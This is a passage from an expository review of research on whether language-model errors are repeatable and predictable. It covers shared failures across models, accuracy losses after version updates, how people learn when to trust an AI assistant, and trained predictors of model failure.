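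In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for clusters of failures without grouping the questions in advance. If several questions depend on the same missing knowledge, a model should get them right or wrong together. Ali found no detectable clusters among independently drawn answers from one model. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

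These results don't rule out missing abilities. Kelly and colleagues argue that the leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they gave at least one right answer in nearly every family. But a model can meet that standard by answering the three easier questions correctly and failing the fourth every time.

A model may lack an ability that only some questions in a family require. A language model classified about 73 percent of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and in 16 percent of the failed model-question pairs, the error involved a partly hidden or overlapping object. A second model gave similar figures. Suppose a model has to count the keys in four pictures from one family, and the keys overlap in only one. If it can't separate overlapping objects, it will fail that picture every time and pass the other three. Its failure would predict failures on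 other pictures with overlapping objects better than failures on the rest of the family.

Filtering the questions probably lowered the correlation too. An intraclass correlation is higher when families differ more, and the filter removed families that all the models found easy. In ordinary use, a model may handle many kinds of task almost perfectly and struggle with a few, so a failure could predict failures on similar questions better than it does in this benchmark.

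### An earlier test with arithmetic problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used an earlier form of this method in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 of the GSM8K school word problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. This gave them 50 tests, each containing one version of every problem. They tested 25 models with sampling switched off, collecting one answer per version. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15.

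Mirzadeh and colleagues interpret this spread as a sign of fragile reasoning. The spread does show that results differ between near copies, since the scores would otherwise all be the same. But a large gap between the best and worst of 50 scores is normal, because they typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart. For a model that averages 80 percent, the gap would be about 10 points in the mixed case and 18 points in the even case.

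Changing only the names caused less variation in scores than changing the numbers. On the original problems, 21 of the 25 models scored toward the high end of their range on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some models may have seen the originals in training.

The new versions may simply have been harder. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that gives each template its own difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change between the originals and the new versions. The paper also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, and adjusting for this removed half of the remaining significant effects.

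Humanity's First Exam avoids part of this problem because its original questions and near copies are about equally hard. For the 12 best models, average pass^4 differs by at most 4.5 points between the two groups. It also has six attempts per question, which is enough to separate differences between near copies from differences between attempts.

### Different models fail the same question

Within a family, different models tend to fail the same question. Kelly and colleagues found 122 families in which at least two of the 18 models made errors. In 83 of these, a single question accounted for at least half of all the wrong answers. In families where at least three models made errors, the most-failed question received 61 percent of them on average. If each model's errors had fallen on a random question, the figure would have been 43 percent. (It would be more than 25 percent because the most-failed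 question is chosen after the results are known.)

In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same near copy. Together, the 18 models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at it, but only 11 in 324 attempts at the other three questions. The researchers had checked this family by hand, and the other 30 answers to the near copy matched the official one, so a mistake in the question is a less likely cause. The difficulty seems to lie in some detail of that question rather than in the type of task.

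The researchers' selection of questions may exaggerate this concentration. If a family contains one question that is hard for most models and three that each entered the benchmark after a single wrong answer, most errors will fall on the hard one.

### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two measures used in research on shared errors, joint failure and error agreement. Joint failure is the chance that two models are both wrong when at least one is, which is the Jaccard overlap of their failure sets. Error agreement is the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

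*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer, using two large public collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, with 71 models, they agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed among the wrong options. In the second, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

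These figures don't show whether models fail the same questions. Two models could share only five failures and still have an error agreement of 100 percent. Wrong official answers could also explain part of the trend with accuracy, because two good models that both give the true answer to a mislabeled question appear to share an error.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) begins with error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with the rate expected by chance. Two models that are each 90 percent accurate would match on 82 percent of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they match on 91 percent, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

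Their own measure, CAPA, also uses the probabilities the models give to each option and treats different wrong answers as disagreement. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. But CAPA combines how often two models fail on the same question with how often they give the same wrong answer, so a higher value could come from either.

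The correlation between two models' errors is more useful for predicting joint failure. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 recent models on a mixture of standard tests, and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that converts such a correlation, ρ, and the two models' failure rates, p₁ and p₂, into the chance that both fail:

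chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each fail 5 percent of questions and the correlation between their failures (ρ) is 0.4, they both fail on the same 2.15 percent of questions. The second model therefore fails 43 percent of the questions the first fails, compared with 5 percent if their failures were independent. At the same 5 percent failure rate, a model that fails a question in Humanity's First Exam has only a 14 to 24 percent chance of failing a near copy of it.

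Another model's failure on the same question may therefore predict a model's failure better than its own failure on a similar question does. This conclusion is tentative because the two estimates come from different questions and models. Gorbett and colleagues found a lower correlation, 0.25, when 15 open models judged whether statements were true. At that correlation, two models that each fail 5 percent of the time would share about 29 percent of their failures.

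Using a model from another company as a checker seems to help only slightly, if at all. On MMLU-Pro, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.40 between models from the same company and 0.38 between models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference, 0.36 within companies and 0.26 across them, when they trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the models' internal activity. But the share of false statements that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8 percent within companies to 8.9 percent across them. With a different kind of classifier, it rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. How often two models fail together depends on their error rates as well as the correlation, so a more accurate checker from the same company can be the better choice.

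Almost all models may fail a few of the same questions. Chen tested 67 models on 330 problems from MATH-500, and all of them failed the same 17, or 5.2 percent. A calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail only 2.3 percent. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, and some of these failures may come from a wrong official answer or a grading program that missed an equivalent formula.

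### Shared difficulty and separate reactions

Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text makes different questions harder for different models, but the same questions can still be hard for all of them. Suppose two models each fail a question about overlapping keys 60 percent of the time and an ordinary counting question 5 percent of the time. If irrelevant text raises the first model's failure rate on the keys question to 70 percent and lowers the second model's to 50 percent, both models still fail it much more often than the counting question.

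How hard a question is probably depends mostly on what it requires, which is the same for every model. If a picture shows overlapping keys, for example, they overlap for every model that sees it. A developer can therefore use other models' failures to find questions worth testing. The effect of extra text is more likely to depend on which answers a particular model scores almost equally and which of those the text favors.

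## How people learn when to trust a model

A stable pattern of failures helps users only if they can work out what it is. They can't look up a model's failure rate on the question in front of them, so they have to estimate it from the successes and failures they have seen.

### A game about an AI assistant's mistakes

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game set on an assembly line. Objects of various shapes, sizes and colors passed by, and players decided whether each one was defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer, and players could either accept it or press a button to get the correct one. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, while pressing the button earned nothing.

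A random rule determined which objects were defective, so players couldn't learn to spot defects on their own. They could make money only by learning when Marvin failed, and the game showed them the result after every choice.

With these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin is right more than 80 percent of the time, because one mistake cancels four correct recommendations. If Marvin fails on 20 of 100 objects at random, a player who accepts every recommendation earns nothing. If all 20 failures are small circles, a player who knows this can accept the other 80 recommendations and earn $3.20. If Marvin were 90 percent accurate but made its mistakes at random, the player would earn only $2.00.

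The researchers varied how complicated Marvin's errors were to describe. In the simpler version, Marvin failed on one combination of two features, such as red squares. Players earned less in the other version, where Marvin failed on two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible explanations for the errors.

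Marvin failed on all small circles, but one player learned this only after several losses. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began rejecting those but kept accepting small blue ones. Several losses later, the player rejected the blue ones but accepted a red one again. The player began to reject all small circles only after losing on that one.

### Why exceptions make a pattern hard to learn

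Bansal and colleagues also varied how reliably the description predicted failure. The table shows the four conditions and what a player would earn on average by accepting a recommendation, calculated from the payoffs.

| Failure rate, objects that fit the description | Failure rate, other objects | Average earnings from accepting, objects that fit | Average earnings from accepting, other objects |
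|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In the first three conditions, the share of players making the best choice rose to 100 percent over time. In the last, it stayed close to 50 percent. Each condition had 25 players. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't making an effort, so typical users might do worse.

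Failures outside the pattern are especially confusing. Suppose the objects that fit the description are small circles, which make up a fifth of all objects. In the last condition, an average of 17 small circles and 12 other objects would fail in every 100, so about 41 percent of the failures would contradict the correct rule. In the first three conditions, every failure is a small circle, so a player who sees a red one and a blue one fail can rule out color as the explanation.

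The last condition is also harder because knowing the rule is worth less. The model is right 85 percent of the time on objects outside the pattern, barely above the 80 percent needed to break even. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the exceptions and how much from the smaller reward.

A failure can look random to a user even if the model always fails on that exact input. Bansal and colleagues point out that the model may use details the user can't see or doesn't consider important. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with irrelevant text suggest that the earlier conversation with a chatbot could be such a detail.

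### When an update makes the model fail in new places

What users have learned about a model can mislead them after a developer replaces it. Bansal and colleagues tested this in a companion study, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. According to a shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), people played 150 rounds, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. Some players got an update compatible with what they had learned. Others got an equally accurate one that introduced errors where the old version had been right. The compatible update improved the joint results of player and Marvin, while the incompatible one made them worse. Performance settled again after the disruption.

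Under the payoffs in *Beyond Accuracy*, a more accurate model can leave a player worse off. Suppose a player has learned to accept 80 of every 100 recommendations, all of them correct. If an update corrects five of the other 20, the player can eventually earn another 20 cents by accepting those too. But if the update also makes one of the 80 trusted recommendations wrong, the player loses 16 cents on it instead of gaining 4, and that 20-cent difference cancels the benefit of the five corrections.

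Ordinary retraining can cause this problem. The researchers simulated updates in three high-stakes fields and found that classifiers trained on more data became more accurate but could be surprisingly incompatible with their old versions. They propose a training objective that lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility.

### Negative flips in language models

Negative flips are inputs that an old version of a model gets right and a new version gets wrong. Their number measures how much an update could mislead experienced users. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted them for open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5 and its successor, Qwen3. Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and Qwen3 got 365 of those wrong. Qwen3's accuracy was still 2.1 points higher, a net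 gain of about 63 correct answers. It must therefore also have corrected about 428 of Qwen2.5's errors, which brings the number of changed results to about 793.

| Update | Change in accuracy, MMLU-Pro | Correct answers lost, MMLU-Pro | Correct answers lost, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 points | 277 of 951 (29.1%) | 85 of 1,047 (8.1%) |
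| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 points | 234 of 826 (28.3%) | 132 of 559 (23.6%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 points | 274 of 999 (27.4%) | 45 of 1,075 (4.2%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 points | 217 of 880 (24.7%) | 32 of 657 (4.9%) |

On MMLU-Pro, each new version got wrong roughly a quarter or more of the questions the old version had answered correctly, even when accuracy rose by 14 points. Many of these losses are probably due to lucky guesses by the old version. If a model knows the answers to 24 percent of ten-option questions and guesses the rest, it will score about 32 percent, like Llama 3, and about a quarter of its correct answers will be lucky guesses. A new version that also had to guess on the questions the old one guessed correctly would get nine-tenths of them wrong. It would lose about 22 percent of the old version's correct answers without being any worse.

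Guessing is much less likely to explain the losses on GSM8K, where models have to work out a number. In one problem, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly gave the teacher's weekly income as $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, the income from 13 classes, as if there were only one weekday.

Sheng and Lu took one answer from each version with sampling switched off, so they couldn't tell a lasting change from a near tie between two answers that happened to go the other way. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) collected ten answers from each version to each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, at a temperature of 0.7, and compared them using a method from clinical psychology that tests whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error would explain. Qwen3 did reliably better than Qwen2.5 on 15.3 percent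 of questions and reliably worse on 12.7 percent. Llama 3.1 did reliably better than Llama 3 on 11.0 percent and reliably worse on 10.3 percent.

The Qwen result is hard to attribute to noise, because the number of successes in ten answers changed by at least nine on half of the reliably changed questions. The Llama result is less certain, because the paper gives two different totals for reliably changed questions, 426 and 591, and uses the same threshold for every question. If a model fails a question half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by two or more successes about half the time, even when nothing has changed.

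Cacioli cautions that the number of Qwen losses was within the range produced by randomly swapping the version labels. But swapping labels only turns gains into losses and vice versa, leaving the number of changed questions the same, so this check doesn't show that the losses were noise.

For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the repeated answers with single answers at temperature zero. The single answers differed on 329 questions, of which 83 (25 percent) had no reliable change. They showed no change on 179 of the 425 questions that had changed reliably. A company that runs its test questions only once before and once after an update can therefore miss many real changes.

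Developers can also update other parts of a system. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines negative flips caused by replacing the component that retrieves documents for a query. A chatbot might therefore get worse on some questions even if its language model hasn't changed.

### Guessing how a model will do on another question

People also use a model's answer to one question to judge whether it will get others right. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of this. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw its response to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, from school subjects to logic puzzles.

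Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the researchers trained a BERT model to find pairs that were more likely to do so. For random pairs, the model predicted a 46 percent chance that someone would revise an estimate after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, since the training data favored pairs that changed people's minds, but participants' responses also showed a stronger reaction to wrong answers.

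A more capable model can cause more mistakes if it gives people the wrong idea of what it can do. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, people use one model only for arithmetic, which is all it can do. Another model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, and people who see it succeed may trust it with all three. If they ask about each equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong.

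Llama-2-70B correctly tracked soccer players who swapped positions. This raised people's expectations that it would solve a very similar problem, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also estimated how well people's expectations matched the results of eight models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for users who would rely on a model if they thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of being right. It had the worst score, 0.379, for users who would require 99 percent, while the much weaker Alpaca-7B had the best, 0.392.

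This reversal is weak evidence that better models are more dangerous. At the 99 percent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on people's expectations for questions the model got wrong. Judging by the scores, people gave GPT-4 about a 62 percent chance of success on those questions and Alpaca about 61 percent. These expectations also came from BERT, and each one followed a single observed answer. People expected all the models to succeed on many questions that the models failed, which is the more useful finding.

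### Does an easy question make the answer safe?

Without experience of similar questions, a user might trust a model on anything that seems easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether this trust is justified in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024). Human difficulty was a useful guide, because the models also tended to do better on questions that people found easy. But even for the larger models with more fine-tuning, there was no range of questions so easy that the models made no errors or people reliably caught them.

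These models were more accurate overall, but OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense* reports that wrong answers made up a larger share of their unsuccessful responses. That makes failures harder to notice, because a user can see when a model declines to answer but may not recognize a false answer.

Those results are now out of date as measurements of model ability. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar problems in models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the examples were selected, they show that the problems still occurred, but not how often. The best current models get most of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam right but fail a few of them on every attempt, so people still can't assume that a model will answer an easy question correctly.

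### What people do with conflicting answers

More recent experiments have tested whether people notice inconsistency in a language model's responses. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. One participant trusted it less because it didn't answer simple questions consistently.

In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some explanations for its wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

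People agreed with 83.3 percent of the wrong answers that had consistent explanations, 69.7 percent of those with contradictory explanations, and about 73 percent of those with no explanation. A contradiction therefore removed the extra trust that an explanation usually added, but most people still accepted the wrong answer. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

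*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a larger difference in an experiment with 604 people. Participants agreed with 85.15 percent of consistent responses and 62.33 percent of inconsistent ones. Correctness affected agreement less than consistency did. Participants who had first watched a short video presenting language models as machines were less likely to rely on the inconsistent responses.

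These experiments varied consistency within one response, not between repeated answers to the same question. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) comes closer to testing repeated answers because it showed people several responses at once. Seeing several responses had no statistically significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable people judged the system to be. Some participants compared the responses to check the information, but others took disagreement as a sign of broader knowledge, especially when they had asked for advice.

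People are therefore right to be wary when a model contradicts itself. Consistent answers should reassure them less, because the larger models in Pinhanez and colleagues' tests usually repeated their wrong answers.

### From a simple game to a chatbot

The Marvin experiments give only indirect evidence about today's chatbots, and several differences suggest that learning when to trust a chatbot would be harder. Players in the experiments saw every relevant feature and learned the result of every choice. People who ask a chatbot for a fact they don't know may never find out whether the answer was wrong.

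Current models' failures also resemble the hardest Marvin condition in one respect. Kelly and colleagues found that a model that fails one question is more likely to fail its near copies, though it usually still gets them right. Someone who avoids all similar questions after seeing such a failure will miss many good answers. But if they see the model answer a near copy correctly, they may wrongly conclude that the first failure was a fluke.

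Unlike Marvin's players, chatbot users can ask for sources, check a calculation or use their own knowledge of the subject. When Theta answered without explanations, adding links to sources lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 percent and raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2 to 73.4 percent. These sources were real and mostly accurate, so poor ones might not help.

Researchers still have little direct evidence on how the pattern of a model's errors affects what people learn about when to trust it. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research had compared different patterns. Researchers could test this by having people repeatedly use chatbots that are equally accurate but differ in how often they fail again on the same inputs, then measuring how well people predict the next failure.

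### Knowing the failure rate of a kind of task

Users deciding whether to use a model for a task, such as translating emails or adding up expenses, may need to know only how often it fails at that kind of task, not which individual questions it will fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers provide this information by describing how a system performs on different groups of inputs.

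Under Marvin's payoffs, if Marvin fails on 10 percent of one kind of object, a player who accepts every recommendation earns an average of 2 cents per object. A player who also knew exactly which objects Marvin would get wrong could earn 3.6 cents. Knowing the failure rate alone therefore provides more than half of the possible benefit. If the failures vary at random between attempts, knowing more about individual objects can't increase the player's earnings.

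A user can also learn a model's failure rate on one kind of question without seeing the same question twice. If the model answers all 14 randomly chosen questions of that kind correctly, the user can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 20 percent. To be equally confident that it is below 1 percent, the user would need to check about 300 answers without finding an error. Personal experience can therefore guide everyday use, but not high-stakes use, which requires systematic testing.

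Choosing which kinds of task to trust a model with is harder. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks based on the same data set, and that their general expertise in a subject didn't explain this. A model that predicts one fact about people well may predict another badly, so good results in a broad subject aren't enough reason to trust a model with every task in it.

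Updates can change the rates too. In Cacioli's tests, Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, psychology and economics, while Qwen3 got worse at law and better at the other three. A user who knew only that the new version had a higher average score would not have known to check physics or law again. A user would be more likely to notice such declines by testing the new version on a small set of questions for each important task, asking each question several times.

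## How well any rule could predict failures

Even a user who knew a model's exact failure rate on every input couldn't say which inputs it would get wrong next time, because an input with a failure rate of 0.5 fails half the time for no visible reason. This limits how well any person or program can predict failures.

### The limit that chance sets

Suppose a predictor states a probability of failure, q, for an input whose true failure rate is f. If the outcome counts as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the expected squared error of the prediction is

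f(1 − q)² + (1 − f)q² = f(1 − f) + (q − f)²

The first term doesn't depend on the prediction, and the second is zero when the prediction equals f. So even a predictor that gave the exact f for every input would have an average squared error equal to the average of f(1 − f).

For the image classifier that Jordan retrained 60,000 times, this average is about 0.021. Predicting the overall failure rate, 0.056, for every image would give an error of 0.056 × 0.944, or about 0.053. Using each image's f instead removes 0.032 of that error, so at most about 60 percent of the variation in which images fail can be predicted from the image, and the rest depends on the training run.

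The predictable share always equals the intraclass correlation for repeated runs. If the model is equally likely to fail on every question, as in the even case at the start, that correlation is zero and no rule can do better than predicting the average failure rate for every question.

A few runs are enough to learn most of what can be predicted. The table shows how well someone could predict a new copy of Jordan's classifier from earlier copies by combining each image's record with the overall average in the best proportion.

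| What the predictor knows | Average squared error | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate only | 0.053 | 0% |
| Results of one earlier copy | 0.034 | 36% |
| Results of five earlier copies | 0.025 | 53% |
| Results of ten earlier copies | 0.023 | 56% |
| Every image's exact failure rate | 0.021 | 60% |

Given the results of one earlier copy of the model, the best prediction is a 62 percent chance of failure on each image that copy got wrong and about a 2 percent chance on each of the others.

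### Knowing the wording and the version raises the limit

The 60 percent limit applies to someone who knows how the classifier was trained but not which copy they will get. For any one finished copy, every f is 0 or 1, so the limit rises to 100 percent. But the obvious way to find out whether f is 0 or 1 for an image is to run that copy on it.

Each detail the predictor knows can raise the limit but never lower it. For the base-sized BERT models that Zhong and colleagues retrained, the same calculation gives a limit of about 66 percent when both training stages vary and 72 percent when the predictor knows which pretrained model was used. The wording of a prompt can matter much more. For a model like Qwen-2 7B, which was consistent under one prompt but not across prompts, a predictor that doesn't know the prompt lacks most of the information it needs.

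Even when the question, wording and model version are fixed, models differ in how predictable their failures are. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort fails nearly the same questions every time, so the limit on how well any rule could predict its failures is about 96 percent. At low effort, the limit is only about 60 percent.

### How many successes are enough?

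A few runs can predict failures across a whole test fairly well, but they can't establish that a model is safe on one particular input. Suppose a company has sent the same prompt 30 times and received a correct answer every time. If the failure rate were 9.5 percent, this would still happen 5 percent of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so at 95 percent confidence the company can't rule out a failure rate that high.

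For a long record, this upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of successes, so it takes about 3,000 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate of 0.1 percent. The studies described earlier often used ten repeats, and ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent.

These figures don't account for anything the user already knows. If a model rarely gives different results on the same input, as is the case for GPT-6.2 Astra at high effort, even one success is good evidence that the next attempt will succeed. But that consistency is an average over many inputs, and the input the company cares about may be an exception.

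Results on similar questions are easier to collect, because a user gets them from ordinary use. They help predict failures only to the extent that outcomes on similar questions are correlated. If the intraclass correlation within groups of similar questions is ρ, knowing a group's exact failure rate would explain only a share ρ of the variance in outcomes, and knowing the outcome on one similar question would explain only ρ².

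In Humanity's First Exam, the correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the best models. If this correlation holds for single answers, a family's exact failure rate would predict 9 to 20 percent of the variation, and one answer to a near copy would predict about 1 to 4 percent. Thirty successes on near copies are therefore evidence about the family's average, but the model could still always get one member wrong.

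### Predictors trained on past results

Researchers have tried to predict a model's failures by training a program, called an assessor, on the model's graded answers. The assessor takes a new question, without the model's answer, and estimates the chance that the model will get it right. If these estimates are accurate, a company can send questions the model is likely to get wrong to a person or another model instead.

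The most detailed study is by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for rating questions, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural sciences a question requires, or how unusual it is. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. They added a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, then trained a simple classifier for each of 15 models to predict from these 19 numbers whether the model would answer correctly.

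In the version they published in 2026, one 14-billion-parameter model has ability ratings of 4.2 to 4.5 on three reasoning scales. A typical school word problem from the GSM8K benchmark requires levels of only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model solves 90.5 percent of the benchmark. It solves 13.3 percent of a set of olympiad problems that require levels of around 4 and sometimes 5.

An ability of 4 means that the model succeeds on about half of the questions at level 4. The scales' predictions are therefore most confident for questions far below or far above a model's ability. For questions near that ability, the predicted chance of success is only about 50%.

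Discrimination measures how well the assessor's predictions rank successes above failures. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average accuracy for every question. The assessor's average score, weighted toward the more accurate models, was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. Its probabilities were also well calibrated, differing from the observed success rate by an average of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

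On familiar tasks, a Llama model fine-tuned on the full text of the questions did equally well, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. Seeing the exact wording gave no advantage here, although it should raise the limit on prediction. Perhaps the effects of wording were small, or the training data contained too few examples for the model to learn them.

Part of the 0.84 score probably comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, which would make the predictor less useful as a warning system than it sounds. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27 to 99 percent across the 20 benchmarks. Suppose a test draws half its questions from a benchmark on which a model scores 99 percent and half from one on which it scores 34 percent. A predictor that only recognized the source of each question would score 0.86, even though it couldn't tell which questions within either benchmark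 the model would fail.

The study's checks also suggest that some of the signal comes from superficial features of the questions. An assessor given only measures of how unusual a question was, how much material it contained and how hard it was to guess still scored 0.74 on familiar tasks, but only 0.64 on new benchmarks. An assessor given everything except these three measures scored 0.83 and 0.73, so the ratings of ability and knowledge are also predictive without them.

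Predictions within a single benchmark have been much worse in some tests. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) trained assessors to predict the failures of 41 models on MMLU-Pro, using 12 combinations of a classifier and a way of turning the question's text into numbers. Most were close to chance, and the best reached a discrimination of about 0.7. The assessors were even less useful on a different benchmark.

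Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured the share of questions a model can be allowed to answer if errors must stay below a chosen level, which is closer to what a user needs. Some pairs of model and assessor could accept many questions when up to 20 percent of the accepted answers could be wrong. That limit is not very demanding, since the best model was right 75 percent of the time without an assessor. The share fell sharply when the limit was 10 percent, and was close to zero for every pair when it was below 5 percent.

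More recent results within one subject are better. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimates several abilities for each of 41 models and uses them to predict answers to new questions. Average discrimination was 0.77 to 0.86 when it estimated abilities on one benchmark and predicted answers on another. Poor text features may therefore explain some of PredictaBoard's weak results.

Zhou and colleagues list lucky guesses, sampling and sensitivity to prompts among the causes of unpredictability that no assessor can remove. Sensitivity to prompts belongs on this list only if the assessor can't see the prompt or learn from it. Errors in grading and in the demand ratings also add noise, so better graders could raise the scores even if the models stayed the same. We can't tell how close 0.84 comes to the real limit without repeated answers to each question.

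### Do the predictions survive a new model or a new wording?

An assessor would be more useful if it didn't need retraining after every model update. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained one predictor on the graded answers of eight models and tested it on two others. Unlike an assessor, their main predictor receives the answer as well as the question. Its discrimination was 0.88 for both new models, at least as high as that of predictors trained specifically on each one.

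This doesn't show that the two new models fail in the same places as the old ones, because a predictor that sees the answer can use its own knowledge to check it. When the researchers removed the answering model's name from a version that saw only the chosen option, discrimination barely changed, from 0.852 to 0.847. The predictor seems to work mainly by checking the answer itself and to depend little on which model gave it.

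Changing the subject matter caused more trouble. A predictor trained on MMLU still ranked answers well on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, but its probabilities were off by about 0.105 on average. Adjusting them with 5 percent of the new data set reduced the average error to 0.031. A company that moves a predictor to a new task will therefore probably need to grade some answers from that task before relying on the predictor's probabilities.

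Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict its own failures better than another model can. Llama3-70B, trained to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, was right 77.6 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to predict the same thing about Llama, was right 78.2 percent of the time. They conclude that models have little privileged knowledge of their own failures. But Llama answered about 78.3 percent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done just as well, and by this measure neither model showed much insight into Llama's failures.

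Predicting failures is harder after an ordinary update than for an unfamiliar model, because the user wants to know which particular answers will change. Sheng and Lu counted the correct answers lost between versions of open models and concluded that no universal signal predicts these losses.

No one seems to have tested assessors on reworded questions. An assessor based on demand ratings should give nearly the same prediction for every faithful paraphrase, since the demands stay the same. It could correctly predict a question's average failure rate across wordings, but not which wording causes the failure.

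### Agreement as a warning signal

A user without graded results can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Self-consistency voting takes the most common answer as the final one and uses the share of answers that match it as a measure of confidence.

Free-text answers need to be grouped by meaning before they are compared, because two sentences can differ in wording and mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in 2024 as a way to detect made-up answers, is the sum of −p × log(p) over these groups, where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all give the year 1912 in different words, there is one group and the entropy is 0. If eight give 1912 and two give 1913, it is 0.50. Users can treat a high value as a warning that the model is unsure.

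Ganesh and colleagues give an example of an error that such a check can catch in one model and miss in another. A medical exam question describes a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant, with fever and joint pain, whose doctors are testing for Lyme disease. Llama-3-8B and its fine-tuned version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both wrongly chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, Llama-3-8B changed its answer, which would have alerted a careful user. Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, and this consistency would have been falsely reassuring.

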